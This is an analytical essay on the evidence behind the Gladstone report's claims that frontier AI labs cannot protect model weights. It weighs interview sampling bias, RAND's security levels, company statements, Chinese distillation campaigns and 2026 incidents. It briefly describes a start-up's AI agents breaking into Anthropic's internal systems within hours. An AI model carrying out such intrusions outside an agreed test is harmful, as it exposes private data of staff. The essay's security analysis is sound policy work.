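The largest group of accusations against Chinese developers is about distillation. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made wider accusations. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

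The US government took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the accusation against Chinese entities in a memorandum. The State Department sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing took protecting intellectual property seriously.

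On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), they wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had drawn billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The firms spread their requests over many accounts, cloud resellers and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", and switched routes when a provider blocked them. The agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that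 distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. The agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in general, but object to the fraudulent accounts and the evasion.

None of this involved weights, though coverage of it can suggest otherwise. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), an article on the Kratsios memorandum, describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract frontier models. Anyone who stole a model's weights would have its full capabilities, but Kratsios says in the same article that the imitators can't replicate those and instead produce similar models to sell more cheaply.

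Distillers get more from a model when they can see its reasoning, the working it writes out before its answer, because the imitating model can learn the steps as well as the result. American companies therefore hide that text. In August 2026 Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reported on a paper describing a flaw that exposed the full reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone had reported the flaw in May, but the companies hadn't fixed it. The researchers found signs that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, had learned from such reasoning, but they called their results "suggestive but inconclusive". In October Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers at Xint move reasoning from one model to another. These are security failures at frontier labs,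 and they fit what Gladstone's sources said about how slowly labs fix known problems.

The distillation campaigns are also weak evidence against regular theft of weights. A company that had Claude's weights could generate answers on its own machines, reasoning included, and would not need 24,000 fake accounts. When Harris and Harris guessed which Chinese companies were receiving stolen algorithmic secrets, they listed Alibaba and DeepSeek, both of which are among the six firms that the agencies caught collecting answers. But running a very large model takes chips that American export controls make scarce in China, so buying answers could be cheaper even for a company that had the weights. An intelligence service might also keep stolen weights for itself.

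By early December 2026 no lab, court or government agency appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen a frontier model's weights. Silence from the labs and the government is slightly better evidence against theft than silence from the thieves. The OpenAI breach stayed out of the news for more than a year, so labs can keep bad news quiet, and agencies may be withholding what they know to avoid exposing how they learned it. But the thefts that Gladstone described would have taken place by early 2024, nearly three years ago. Since then the US government has named six Chinese companies and had its diplomats complain about distillation, and a confirmed theft of weights would have given it a much stronger complaint.

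## How the testimony was gathered and how much it can show

Gladstone had no confirmed theft to cite, so its case about lab security rests on what employees told its authors in private. After an employee decided to talk, the authors chose what to use, paraphrased it, and removed the lab's name. Reporters then shortened what remained before it reached their readers.

### From a conversation to print

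Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that he and his colleagues already knew who mattered in the field and "had spoken to many of them personally". They then tried to reach all the "key pockets of informed opinion", from lab leaders to worried researchers to people who doubt that AI is dangerous. They also met university researchers in the United States and Britain, AI auditing companies and civil society groups. The interviewer also asked whom they took most seriously, but Harris's published answer doesn't address that.

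Gladstone reached lab staff through what the summary calls "formal and informal contacts", but doesn't define either term. Presumably, formal contacts were meetings that the lab arranged or at least knew about, and informal ones were friends or friends' colleagues. In a Twitter thread that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, Edouard Harris wrote that getting at the truth meant doing "more than just speak to policy and leadership". Gladstone also connected with individual technical researchers, many of whom "came forward on condition of anonymity to share stories".

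"Came forward" suggests that some of these people approached the authors, or at least volunteered more than they were asked for. The authors haven't described a fixed list of questions, recordings, or any arrangement for speakers to approve the paraphrases, either in the summary or to reporters. So a reader can't tell whether a researcher raised the subject of security unprompted or took the easier step of agreeing when one of the authors raised it.

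An earlier document gives some idea of how Harris and colleagues wrote up what they had heard. In the survey they sent to the State Department in November 2023, they wrote "we assess" that security at many frontier labs was "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a nation-state attacker". The best-known sentence of the 2024 report is almost the same, but it calls the attacker "sophisticated" instead of "nation-state" and attributes the judgement to many of the labs' own technical staff.

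The words are the authors' own, but it is less clear whose opinion they express. Staff opinion probably lay behind both versions, because outsiders could hardly assess a lab's security without asking somebody inside it. The authors were still questioning researchers in December, so they may also have heard the same view from more people over the winter. But the two documents don't rule out that the authors attributed their own judgement, which some staff shared, to the staff because it sounded better that way.

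The survey credits the leading labs with some precautions, a detail that press accounts of the 2024 report leave out. It says that employees who need to use a model often have to go through an interface that accepts an input and returns an output, so they never handle the weights. This would limit what a careless or disloyal employee could leak, but it seems at odds with the former OpenAI researcher's later account of a flaw that let anyone copy the weights.

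A reader who has only the public summary faces a different problem, because its citation for the claim of inadequate security leads only to Gladstone's own work. Harris and colleagues cite the section of their own survey on notable companies and their products. That section lists developers and models but doesn't cover how any of them guards its weights. The survey's passage on theft comes more than twenty pages later and cites no source for its verdict on security.

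Some of the paraphrasing makes it hard to tell who said what. Edouard Harris told Perrigo that one of the "big themes" among people at the frontier was that the work is "a bit of a Russian roulette game to some extent". That image may have come from an employee or from Harris himself. In the 2023 survey, a passage on company culture uses phrases such as "it has been suggested" and "concerns have been expressed" without indicating how many people had spoken.

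Gladstone also removed the names of the labs. This protects the speakers, since a lab with a few hundred researchers could often work out who had made a complaint. But readers can't tell whether several stories describe one badly run company or more than one. They also can't tell which labs have good security, and a lab with bad security can let them assume the story was about a competitor.

Anonymity hides the labs' identities better in the individual stories than in the general verdict. The executive summary of the 2023 survey lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers of proprietary systems, then states that "these labs largely lack" the security to stop states from taking their models. The survey got far less attention than the document that followed it.

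Reporters summarized the evidence in a sentence or two. Harris and colleagues had written that "conversations with over two hundred stakeholders" informed the plan, and VentureBeat kept the word "conversations". Egan called them interviews in a CNN story, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. GZERO Media wrote that Gladstone had interviewed more than 200 people "about what risks keep them up at night". The word "interview" suggests a common procedure. If Gladstone really asked people what keeps them up at night, the question would have invited worry, because it more or less assumes that something does, but the phrase is more likely a journalist's.

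Perrigo described the 200 as experts, including employees at four labs, but the total also counted officials, cloud providers and safety groups. Neither the summary nor any of these press accounts gives the number who worked at a lab. A reader could easily conclude that 200 AI insiders had given warnings, when the number of insiders might be 20 or 120.

The Washington Times story about the lab security official who doubted that China had stolen anything was relayed by more people than any other account. They all thought the official's reasoning was foolish, so they probably didn't make it sound more sensible in the retelling.

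### Why the speakers wanted anonymity

Perrigo reports Jeremie Harris's explanation that many of the people who shared concerns had considered going public but decided they would probably lose their ability to influence key decisions. That is somewhat different from fearing the loss of a salary or a lawsuit, though those fears may have mattered too. People with this fear think they have some influence inside the company and want to keep it.

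The explanation makes sense, because a safety researcher who embarrasses the company in a newspaper is unlikely to be included when managers decide whether to release the next model. It also means that the employees had a purpose in talking to Gladstone, which was writing for the State Department. An employee who had failed to persuade managers could hope that the government would do better. Harris more or less said so when he told Perrigo that Gladstone had served as "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe.

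People who want a change tend to emphasize whatever supports it. An employee who wanted the government to force a lab to improve its security would lead with the worst example and might not mention that the lab had since fixed it. Most whistleblowers do this, and it isn't dishonest, but it means Gladstone heard the case for intervention from people who had chosen to speak to someone who could act on it.

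### The December poll

Gladstone tried once to put numbers on what researchers thought. In December 2023, according to Edouard Harris's thread, it "quietly polled a handful of frontier AI researchers" about the risk of catastrophe in the coming year. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent.

The published versions of the question differ. In the thread, Harris gave it as the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. Egan reported it as the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" that year. The world could start on a path to catastrophe in 2024 without anything bad happening until 2030, so someone might reasonably answer 20 per cent to Harris's version and 1 per cent to Egan's. Nobody outside Gladstone knows which wording the researchers answered.

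Mowshowitz, who thinks the risk from AI is large, found the question odd even in the "global and irreversible" form. He asked whether an AI campaign that swung the American presidential election would count. He thought his own answer would be near the bottom of the range under Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, which is at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage.

A range also leaves out most of a poll's results, because it gives only the lowest and highest answers. The other respondents could all have said 5 per cent or all have said 18, and if the handful was five people, one unusual respondent could have produced the whole upper half of the range. According to Egan, the report warned that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias. The same warning could have applied to most of the testimony in the report, but it is known to have been attached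 only to the poll.

No disaster of that size occurred in 2024, but this is only weak evidence against the poll, because even the most pessimistic respondent put the chance of avoiding one at 80%. A year without one was likely whether the researchers were well calibrated or several times too worried.

The poll shows that Gladstone could ask several lab employees the same question and report the answers without exposing anyone. Security would have been a better subject, because researchers know whether they could walk out with a copy of the weights but have no special way of knowing the probability of a world-changing accident. If Gladstone asked a group of staff whether they could take the weights and counted the answers, it hasn't put the count in the summary or given it to reporters.

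### Three people out of 200

The objection to Gladstone's sourcing that is hardest to dismiss came from Mowshowitz, who already held a similar view of the labs before he read the report. To show that labs had no adequate precautions against losing control of their systems, the report offered accounts from three people, one of them about a major lab that had tested newly enhanced autonomous agents with no monitoring or controls. Mowshowitz called this evidence anecdotal. He wrote that a sceptic could reasonably assume these were the three most worried people out of 200, describing their biggest concerns, and that three would not be so bad if the other 197 thought things were fine. He wanted percentages, such as the share of those asked who thought their lab was unprepared.

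The objection is strong because three frightening quotations are what one would expect even if almost everybody in the field were calm. Suppose that only 2 per cent of people in the field were alarmed and that Gladstone had picked 200 at random. The chance that none of the 200 would be alarmed is 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8 per cent. The chance of finding exactly one alarmed person is about 7.2 per cent, and exactly two about 14.6 per cent, which leaves about a 76 per cent chance of finding three or more.

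If 30 per cent of the field were alarmed, three or more alarmed people would almost certainly turn up. That result is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely in a field with widespread alarm as in one with very little, so it should barely change the view of anyone who began undecided between the two.

But the 200 included officials and cloud providers, who can't say much about whether a particular lab is ready to contain its own models. The calculation should cover only lab staff, and it depends heavily on how many of them Gladstone interviewed. If it spoke to 50 (an invented figure) and only 2 per cent of lab staff were alarmed, the chance of finding three or more alarmed people would be about 8 per cent. Finding at least three would then be around thirteen times as likely if alarm was widespread. Mowshowitz's figure of 197 contented people is partly an artefact of counting lab staff together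 with everyone else. Gladstone could have strengthened its case considerably by publishing the number of lab staff it interviewed, unless that number was embarrassing.

The sample was also far from random, and most of its biases would have favored worried people. The authors already had friends at the labs, and conversations with those friends had helped shape their expectation that AI would advance very fast. TIME's account of the conversations focuses on "AI safety workers", who usually chose the job because they thought the technology dangerous. Some employees approached the authors themselves, which contented employees rarely do. The authors then chose which remarks to print.

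This can distort a sample badly. Suppose that 10 per cent of a lab's staff are worried about its security, and that worried employees are ten times as likely as the others to talk to Gladstone. Slightly more than half of the people Gladstone hears from will then be worried. If 30 per cent of the staff are worried, the share rises to about four in five. In both cases an interviewer could truthfully report that "many" or "most" of the technical staff he met were concerned, and more interviews through the same friends would not correct the impression.

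Other pressures worked in the opposite direction. Employees who meet the authors in sessions arranged by their employer have good reason to sound satisfied. If worried staff were half as likely as their colleagues to speak up in such meetings, a lab where 30 per cent were worried would look like one where 18 per cent were. The 2023 survey also reports a concern that legal teams at some companies were stopping researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in papers and other public communications. It doesn't say who raised this, but such a rule would keep many people quiet. Employees who know about an actual break-in are probably under the strictest instructions not to talk.

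Fear of reprisal therefore keeps some worried people from talking and makes Gladstone AI depend on those who trust its team personally. It is unknown which effect was larger at the labs in 2023. The selection by friendship and by interest seems strong enough that "many of their own technical staff" shouldn't be read as "most", but it would also be a mistake to assume that only the handful who spoke were worried.

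Mowshowitz complained about the accounts of lost control. The lines Perrigo quoted on security contain no such accounts, only the judgement of "many" staff. That makes the security claim harder to attack as an anecdote, but also harder to examine, because there is no individual account to look at.

### What a biased sample can still establish

Selection bias makes testimony unreliable as evidence of how common an opinion is, but does much less harm to claims about what happened. One truthful witness is enough to establish that a lab left its agents running unmonitored or that a door doesn't lock, even if that witness was the most worried person at the lab. Whether a lab could keep out a foreign intelligence service likewise depends on its systems, not on how many of its staff believe it could.

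Technical staff know some of these things directly, such as what happens when someone breaks a rule. Jeremie Harris also argued to Perrigo that the people who track the risks most closely, who are often the most knowledgeable, tend to be the most concerned. If that's right, worried specialists are the people worth asking. But people who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to become risk specialists, which would produce the same pattern even if they learned nothing alarming on the job. His argument is weaker on security, because security engineers track that risk most closely and he didn't list them among the teams that Gladstone met.

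The speakers were criticising their own employers, which should add some weight to their testimony. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements but admit some that would damage the person who made them, on the theory that people don't say such things unless they are true. Lab employees who describe bad security are in a roughly similar position. Many hold shares or other stakes that would lose value if the government imposed strict rules, and all would have to explain themselves if the company found out.

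Anonymity weakens this, though. A statement that nobody can trace carries little risk for the speaker, and these statements mostly hurt the company and its managers. An employee who had lost an argument about budgets or disliked a particular executive could use one to retaliate. That is a reason to prefer accounts that give some sign of how the speaker knew. A different part of the 2024 report does this better, citing an expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices who judged that the lab was gaming its safety tests. "Technical staff" is much less informative because it covers both the engineer who runs the storage servers and the researcher who has never thought about them.

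Several witnesses who describe the same weakness are far more convincing than one, provided they haven't all heard it from each other. AI researchers in San Francisco know one another, change employers often and go to the same parties. Gladstone could hear one story about a lab's poor security from four people and mistake it for four separate stories. With the lab's name removed, readers couldn't tell that the stories were the same.

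### The authors' own interest

Gladstone sells AI briefings to officials. TIME pointed out that parts of the action plan call for heavy government investment in educating officials about the technology, which could mean more work for the firm. The public summary also lists "Education and training."

The State Department agreed to fund the study before anyone knew what it would find, so that money didn't depend on frightening answers, though funding for future work might have. Gladstone's financial interest is most likely to have affected small choices that outsiders can't see, such as which of two quotations to print or whether to ask a follow-up question that might have made a story less dramatic.

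The Harrises answered the charge by telling TIME that they had run a start-up in Silicon Valley and had the industry's interests at heart. Jeremie Harris said of the motto "move fast and break things" that "we love that philosophy". This is some evidence that they aren't hostile to technology companies. They also proposed measures that would upset many of their friends. None of this addresses the worry about income, because the firm's customers in 2024 were government offices.

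Edouard Harris wrote that he and his co-authors began "with concerns, but no preconceptions" and "went in looking for reasons to change our minds". It is hard to take "no preconceptions" literally. By the time the State Department paid for the study, he and his brother had changed careers over the dangers of AI and had been briefing officials on them for more than a year. They may well have looked hard for contrary evidence. They spoke to sceptics and had government weapons experts attack their analysis in workshops. Those experts were equipped to find faults in an argument about catastrophe, but they would have had no way of knowing whether a researcher's story about his lab was accurate.

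Gladstone has reason to be careful because it depends on the trust of officials, some of whom can ask an intelligence agency what it knows, and of insiders, who would stop talking if the firm twisted their words. An employee who felt misrepresented could also complain to a journalist in confidence, as he did to Gladstone. These risks make outright invention very unlikely, but they do much less to prevent exaggeration, which the insiders might even have welcomed.

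### What an outsider could check

A newspaper that quotes an unnamed person usually has an editor who knows the name and can ask how the person got the information. Gladstone has not described anyone in that role. The three authors made the promises, heard the stories and wrote them up. They could still appoint someone, such as a retired judge or an inspector general with a security clearance, to compare their notes with the published text and report whether the paraphrases are fair. The speakers would have to agree, and some might refuse.

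Journalists can look for the same people. Perrigo's article invites lab employees with concerns to contact him on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A reporter who finds employees this way doesn't depend on Gladstone's circle of friends, but worried people still tend to answer such invitations more often than contented ones. To avoid that bias, someone would have to survey a lab's whole technical staff, with the lab's permission or from a leaked staff list, and ask everyone the same few questions about access and monitoring.

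A lab's own records are better evidence on specific claims than any number of interviews. Access logs would show who could read the weights on a given date, and an experiment that ran without monitoring should at least appear in the record of jobs run on the lab's computers. Outsiders can't see these records, but an auditor or a regulator with legal powers could. They would need to know which lab to visit. Gladstone may have told the State Department this privately, but nobody has said that it did.

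Gladstone could provide the simplest check without outside help by publishing how many current and former lab staff it spoke to, how many of them worked on security, how many labs they came from, and how many thought their employer couldn't keep out a determined state. With at least four labs included, these figures would not identify anyone.

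## How the claims compare with independent evidence

Gladstone hasn't published a count of what lab staff told it, but others have studied the same question without relying on its interviews. The most thorough study, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), came out a few months after Gladstone's report and set out what a lab would have to do to protect its weights from thieves with different capabilities.

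### How RAND built its scale

Sella Nevo and five co-authors also got much of their information from interviews, some with people who stayed anonymous. Unlike Gladstone, they broke down whom they had interviewed. Of their 32 experts, eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six were other senior staff there, and four were independent experts who had worked at such organisations. The rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half therefore had experience inside the labs. Jeremie Harris did not mention lab security staff among the teams he said Gladstone had met. The researchers also published their interview protocol and thanked eighteen advisers by name.

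RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states on a top-priority operation, and lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights. It includes a route if a known real attack had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret. Some routes are mundane, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or finding a second copy of the weights that the lab protects less carefully. Others need a state's resources or willingness to take risks, such as planting a job candidate, tampering with equipment before delivery or staging an armed break-in. A few are cheaper than even many security experts realise. For example, a USB cable on sale for $180 gives an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into.

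With the experts' help, the researchers scored how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with basic protection. They revised the scores over several rounds and in workshops where the experts could debate them. They then generally placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes, including criminals, but open to states, so only a lab that means to resist a state needs to defend against them.

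The scores are still opinions, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. The researchers also warned that they might have underestimated the threat. Many of the national security experts said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

### What each level requires

RAND's five levels describe the attackers that a system can probably withstand, and each comes with a list of minimum measures.

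| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Require a second proof of identity at login; log access to sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops; log sensitive interactions; track copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Let staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard; run an insider threat programme |
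| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave; maintain four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations that top states prioritise most | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for serving customers; maintain eight independent layers |

The lab staff thought their employers' defences were "inadequate to resist" a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. If they had in mind a top state making its best effort, the relevant standard is SL5. The RAND researchers wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", and thought that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies and that developing the missing measures might take five years. On that reading the staff were right, but the same judgment would have been true of every company in the world, so it would not show whether their own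 lab was careless.

It is more informative if they meant weaker attackers, and some of the individual stories do concern lower security levels. A flaw that let any OpenAI employee copy weights undetected would put the system below SL3, which requires protection against insiders. The system would probably fail SL2 as well, because that level requires a lab to log sensitive interactions and keep track of copies. The stories about laptops in cafés are weaker evidence of poor security. SL2 calls for a strict remote work policy, but a lab that keeps its weights on servers can meet the storage rule while its researchers work in cafés. According to Gladstone's 2023 survey, employees often work through interfaces that keep them from handling the weights, and such interfaces are an SL3 measure.

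RAND's researchers listed eight urgent measures, most of which a lab could adopt within about a year, and wrote that frontier AI organisations had not yet adopted them comprehensively. The measures include gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and running insider threat programmes. This finding independently supports the staff's judgment, and it is stronger evidence than the finding that nobody could reach SL5 because it concerns ordinary precautions. RAND didn't grade individual labs, though, so as with Gladstone, a reader can't tell which measures each lab lacked.

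Even SL5 would not guarantee safety, since RAND defines it as a system that someone "could plausibly" claim would thwart most top-priority operations. Selling access to a model makes it harder to protect, because the model has to answer questions from the internet. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. He compared this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. He also said SL5 would not mean shutting a whole company in a sealed building. Most lab work doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply to small groups.

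Some of RAND's own experts disagreed with the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about whether a lab had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Someone who believes SL3 keeps out every attacker could reject the staff's judgment for any lab that had reached that level.

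### Where people have placed the labs

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gave his own estimate of the labs' security in a talk in February 2024, before Gladstone published anything about the staff's views. In Ladish (2024), *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, his "informed guess" was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. He thought they were fairly safe from opportunists, not fully safe from well-resourced criminals, and "definitely not" safe from a top state that made them a priority. His estimate is independent of Gladstone's report but not of RAND's work, because he knew the scale from a short interim report RAND published in 2023 and had talked to its authors. He had also been gone from Anthropic for over a year.

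Ladish's guess also makes the staff's judgment more concrete. His example of an attacker that SL3 should stop was Lapsus$, a group little more than a gang of teenagers. In 2022 it stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chipmaker Nvidia, getting in by deceiving people rather than using advanced hacking tools. If he was right, some frontier labs had reason to fear attackers far weaker than a foreign intelligence service.

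Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, rated Google DeepMind lower. In Situational Awareness, he wrote that the company admitted to being at level 0 of its own 0-to-4 scale, which it had matched to RAND's. He took level 0 to mean only the most basic measures. Yet in the same passage he suggested that DeepMind might have the best security of any lab, because it can use Google's infrastructure. The two remarks are consistent only if level 0 describes a well-defended company that has added no special protection for its models, so the number probably makes DeepMind's security look worse than it was.

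Nevo returned to the subject in 2025 with *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, judging the companies by what they had promised. For models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned security at SL2, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo wrote that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI from hostile states, the United States would "still be years away" from being able to do so. No existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states.

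Nevo blamed incentives. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Gladstone's sources inside the labs described the same pressure. Nevo's essay links to Gladstone's 2025 report, so it isn't fully independent evidence, but his reading of the companies' promises doesn't depend on anything the insiders told Gladstone.

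Ladish's placement was a guess, Aschenbrenner's relied on a company's description of itself, and Nevo's relied on published plans, which a lab may exceed or fail to carry out. None was based on an inspection. The three disagree on the exact level, but none puts a lab near SL4, the level at which it could begin to hold off attacks by states.

### An insider with a name

Most of the people who criticised lab security to Gladstone were anonymous. Aschenbrenner made similar criticisms under his own name. Readers can learn more from a named witness like him, but parts of his case are still disputed.

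According to The New York Times, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024 for leaking information, and he said the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI told the newspaper that his concerns did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The order of events fits both accounts, and the public can't tell who was right without seeing the memo and the evidence for the leak.

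His public essay describes how labs kept their algorithmic secrets more specifically than the 2024 report does. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks or separation of secrets between teams. He also wrote that labs stored them on rented software that he considered easy to hack, and that employees gossiped about them at parties. A researcher would have seen these things firsthand, as would the employees who spoke to Gladstone.

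Aschenbrenner was less convincing when he wrote that labs could barely defend themselves against "scriptkiddies", amateurs who run hacking tools that other people wrote. That would put the labs around SL1, well below the estimate of Ladish, who had worked in lab security. Aschenbrenner was trying to alarm his readers and seems to have exaggerated here.

He also reported that an unnamed senior security expert thought China could probably still take the weights if they were its top priority, even after a crash programme by private companies. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This is close to Gladstone's forecast that thefts would probably succeed without government support, but one anonymous expert adds little to the accounts of other anonymous insiders. Readers also cannot tell whether a later witness, named or not, had already spoken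 to Gladstone.

Aschenbrenner disagreed with the more pessimistic insiders on one point. He thought companies could protect their secrets against ordinary economic espionage, and that the labs had chosen not to try. He noted that trading firms manage it, even though an employee could give away their edge in an hour's conversation.

### What companies have conceded

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic led the rewriting of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing severe risks. In February 2026, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that if the best-resourced states made stealing model weights a top priority, the measures needed to make theft difficult "would be extreme" and seemed to him incompatible in the near term with being a company that develops AI at high speed. He said these views were his own, not Anthropic's.

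When Transformer repeated the statement in August, it left out the condition, which made Karnofsky appear to describe what it would take to stop nation states in general. His claim covered only the strongest attackers making their greatest effort, the case RAND calls SL5, and he cited RAND for the point that nobody could yet reach that level. He isn't a fully independent source either, since RAND's researchers had thanked him for helping to edit, review or think through their study.

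He went further in a passage that got less attention. Anthropic's previous rules appeared to require protection against state-backed theft once its models became capable enough, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of the models reaching that point within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. This claim covers state-backed programmes in general, while his other remark was about the best-resourced states.

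Karnofsky also described a misunderstanding inside Anthropic about ASL-3, the set of protections the company activated in May 2025. Some people there believed ASL-3 should prevent even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic in the time available. Others believed it didn't cover sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met that weaker standard. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so by his account Anthropic probably fell short of SL3 in at least that respect, more than two years after Gladstone's sources had complained.

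Karnofsky's statement is better evidence for the staff's judgment than any of the anonymous remarks Gladstone reported, because he knew the company's security goals from the inside, spoke under his own name, and had an employee's usual reasons to make the company look good. But he was also defending the decision to drop commitments that looked like a promise to pause, and his case was stronger if the old security goals were out of reach.

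Karnofsky thought the commitments had also distorted Anthropic's judgment of its own models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the change, explains that reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt this pressure, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls.

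The company's official position is more guarded. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate top-level research. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to this alone, because a company that slowed down while others didn't could leave the least careful developers in the lead. Instead it plans "moonshot" research into ways of withstanding the best-resourced attackers, which suggests it doesn't yet have such defences. Even SL4 is designed to withstand states' standard operations rather than their highest-priority ones.

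OpenAI has conceded less in public, but Transformer reported that in August 2026 the company delayed the release of its Astra model, paused some internal use and began tightening security controls because the model might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. That is some evidence against the former OpenAI researcher's claim to the Harrises that OpenAI's leaders didn't care. But the company was worried about the model's hacking ability, so these steps don't show how much OpenAI would give up to stop a spy.

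### The incidents of 2026

Three security failures became public between August and October 2026, and each bears on a different part of the testimony.

The reasoning flaw that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind left unfixed between May and August is the closest match to what Gladstone's sources described. In 2025 the Harrises relied on one anonymous man for the claim that OpenAI left known flaws unfixed for months. The dates for the reasoning flaw are public, and all three companies were slow to fix it.

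RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes because its study covers mimicry as well as theft, but this flaw did not give anyone the weights. The episode supports the staff's claim that companies are slow to fix known problems. It provides little evidence about whether a thief could have copied a model.

The intrusion at Anthropic is harder to classify. In October the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into the company's internal systems in under twelve hours, through flaws in other firms' software used for administration and sales. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Spanish-language account of Washington Post reporting, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

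Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that model weights, source code and customers' conversations with Claude were untouched. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and breaking the rules for outside researchers who look for flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, and Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, stressed the connection to Musk, whose own company sells a rival model. Because Cathedral gains customers if the intrusion seems serious, and Anthropic benefits if it seems minor, the points they agree on are the most reliable.

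The accounts agree that an attacker got in quickly and don't appear to dispute that the weights stayed out of reach. The defences around the weights may have held, but nothing in these accounts shows that Cathedral tried to reach the weights, and a state that got in would probably move more slowly to avoid notice. The accounts are more worrying for algorithmic secrets, because researchers discuss methods in meetings and on Slack, and the agents reached both transcripts and messages. Anthropic said that the exposed information concerned only IT, sales and human resources. If so, the secrets were safe this time because they were in other conversations.

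Anthropic's July policy had named "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" as an example of a precaution against opportunistic theft of weights. The company expected to keep meeting that part of its recommendations but did not guarantee it. Three months later, Cathedral got in through third-party applications. In February, Karnofsky had worried that concentrating on weights might have led Anthropic to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, meaning the many small improvements that help against all kinds of attacker. But Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to corporate systems was already an enormous problem for everyone.

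The third case involves an insider. TechSpot reported that authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, accusing the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

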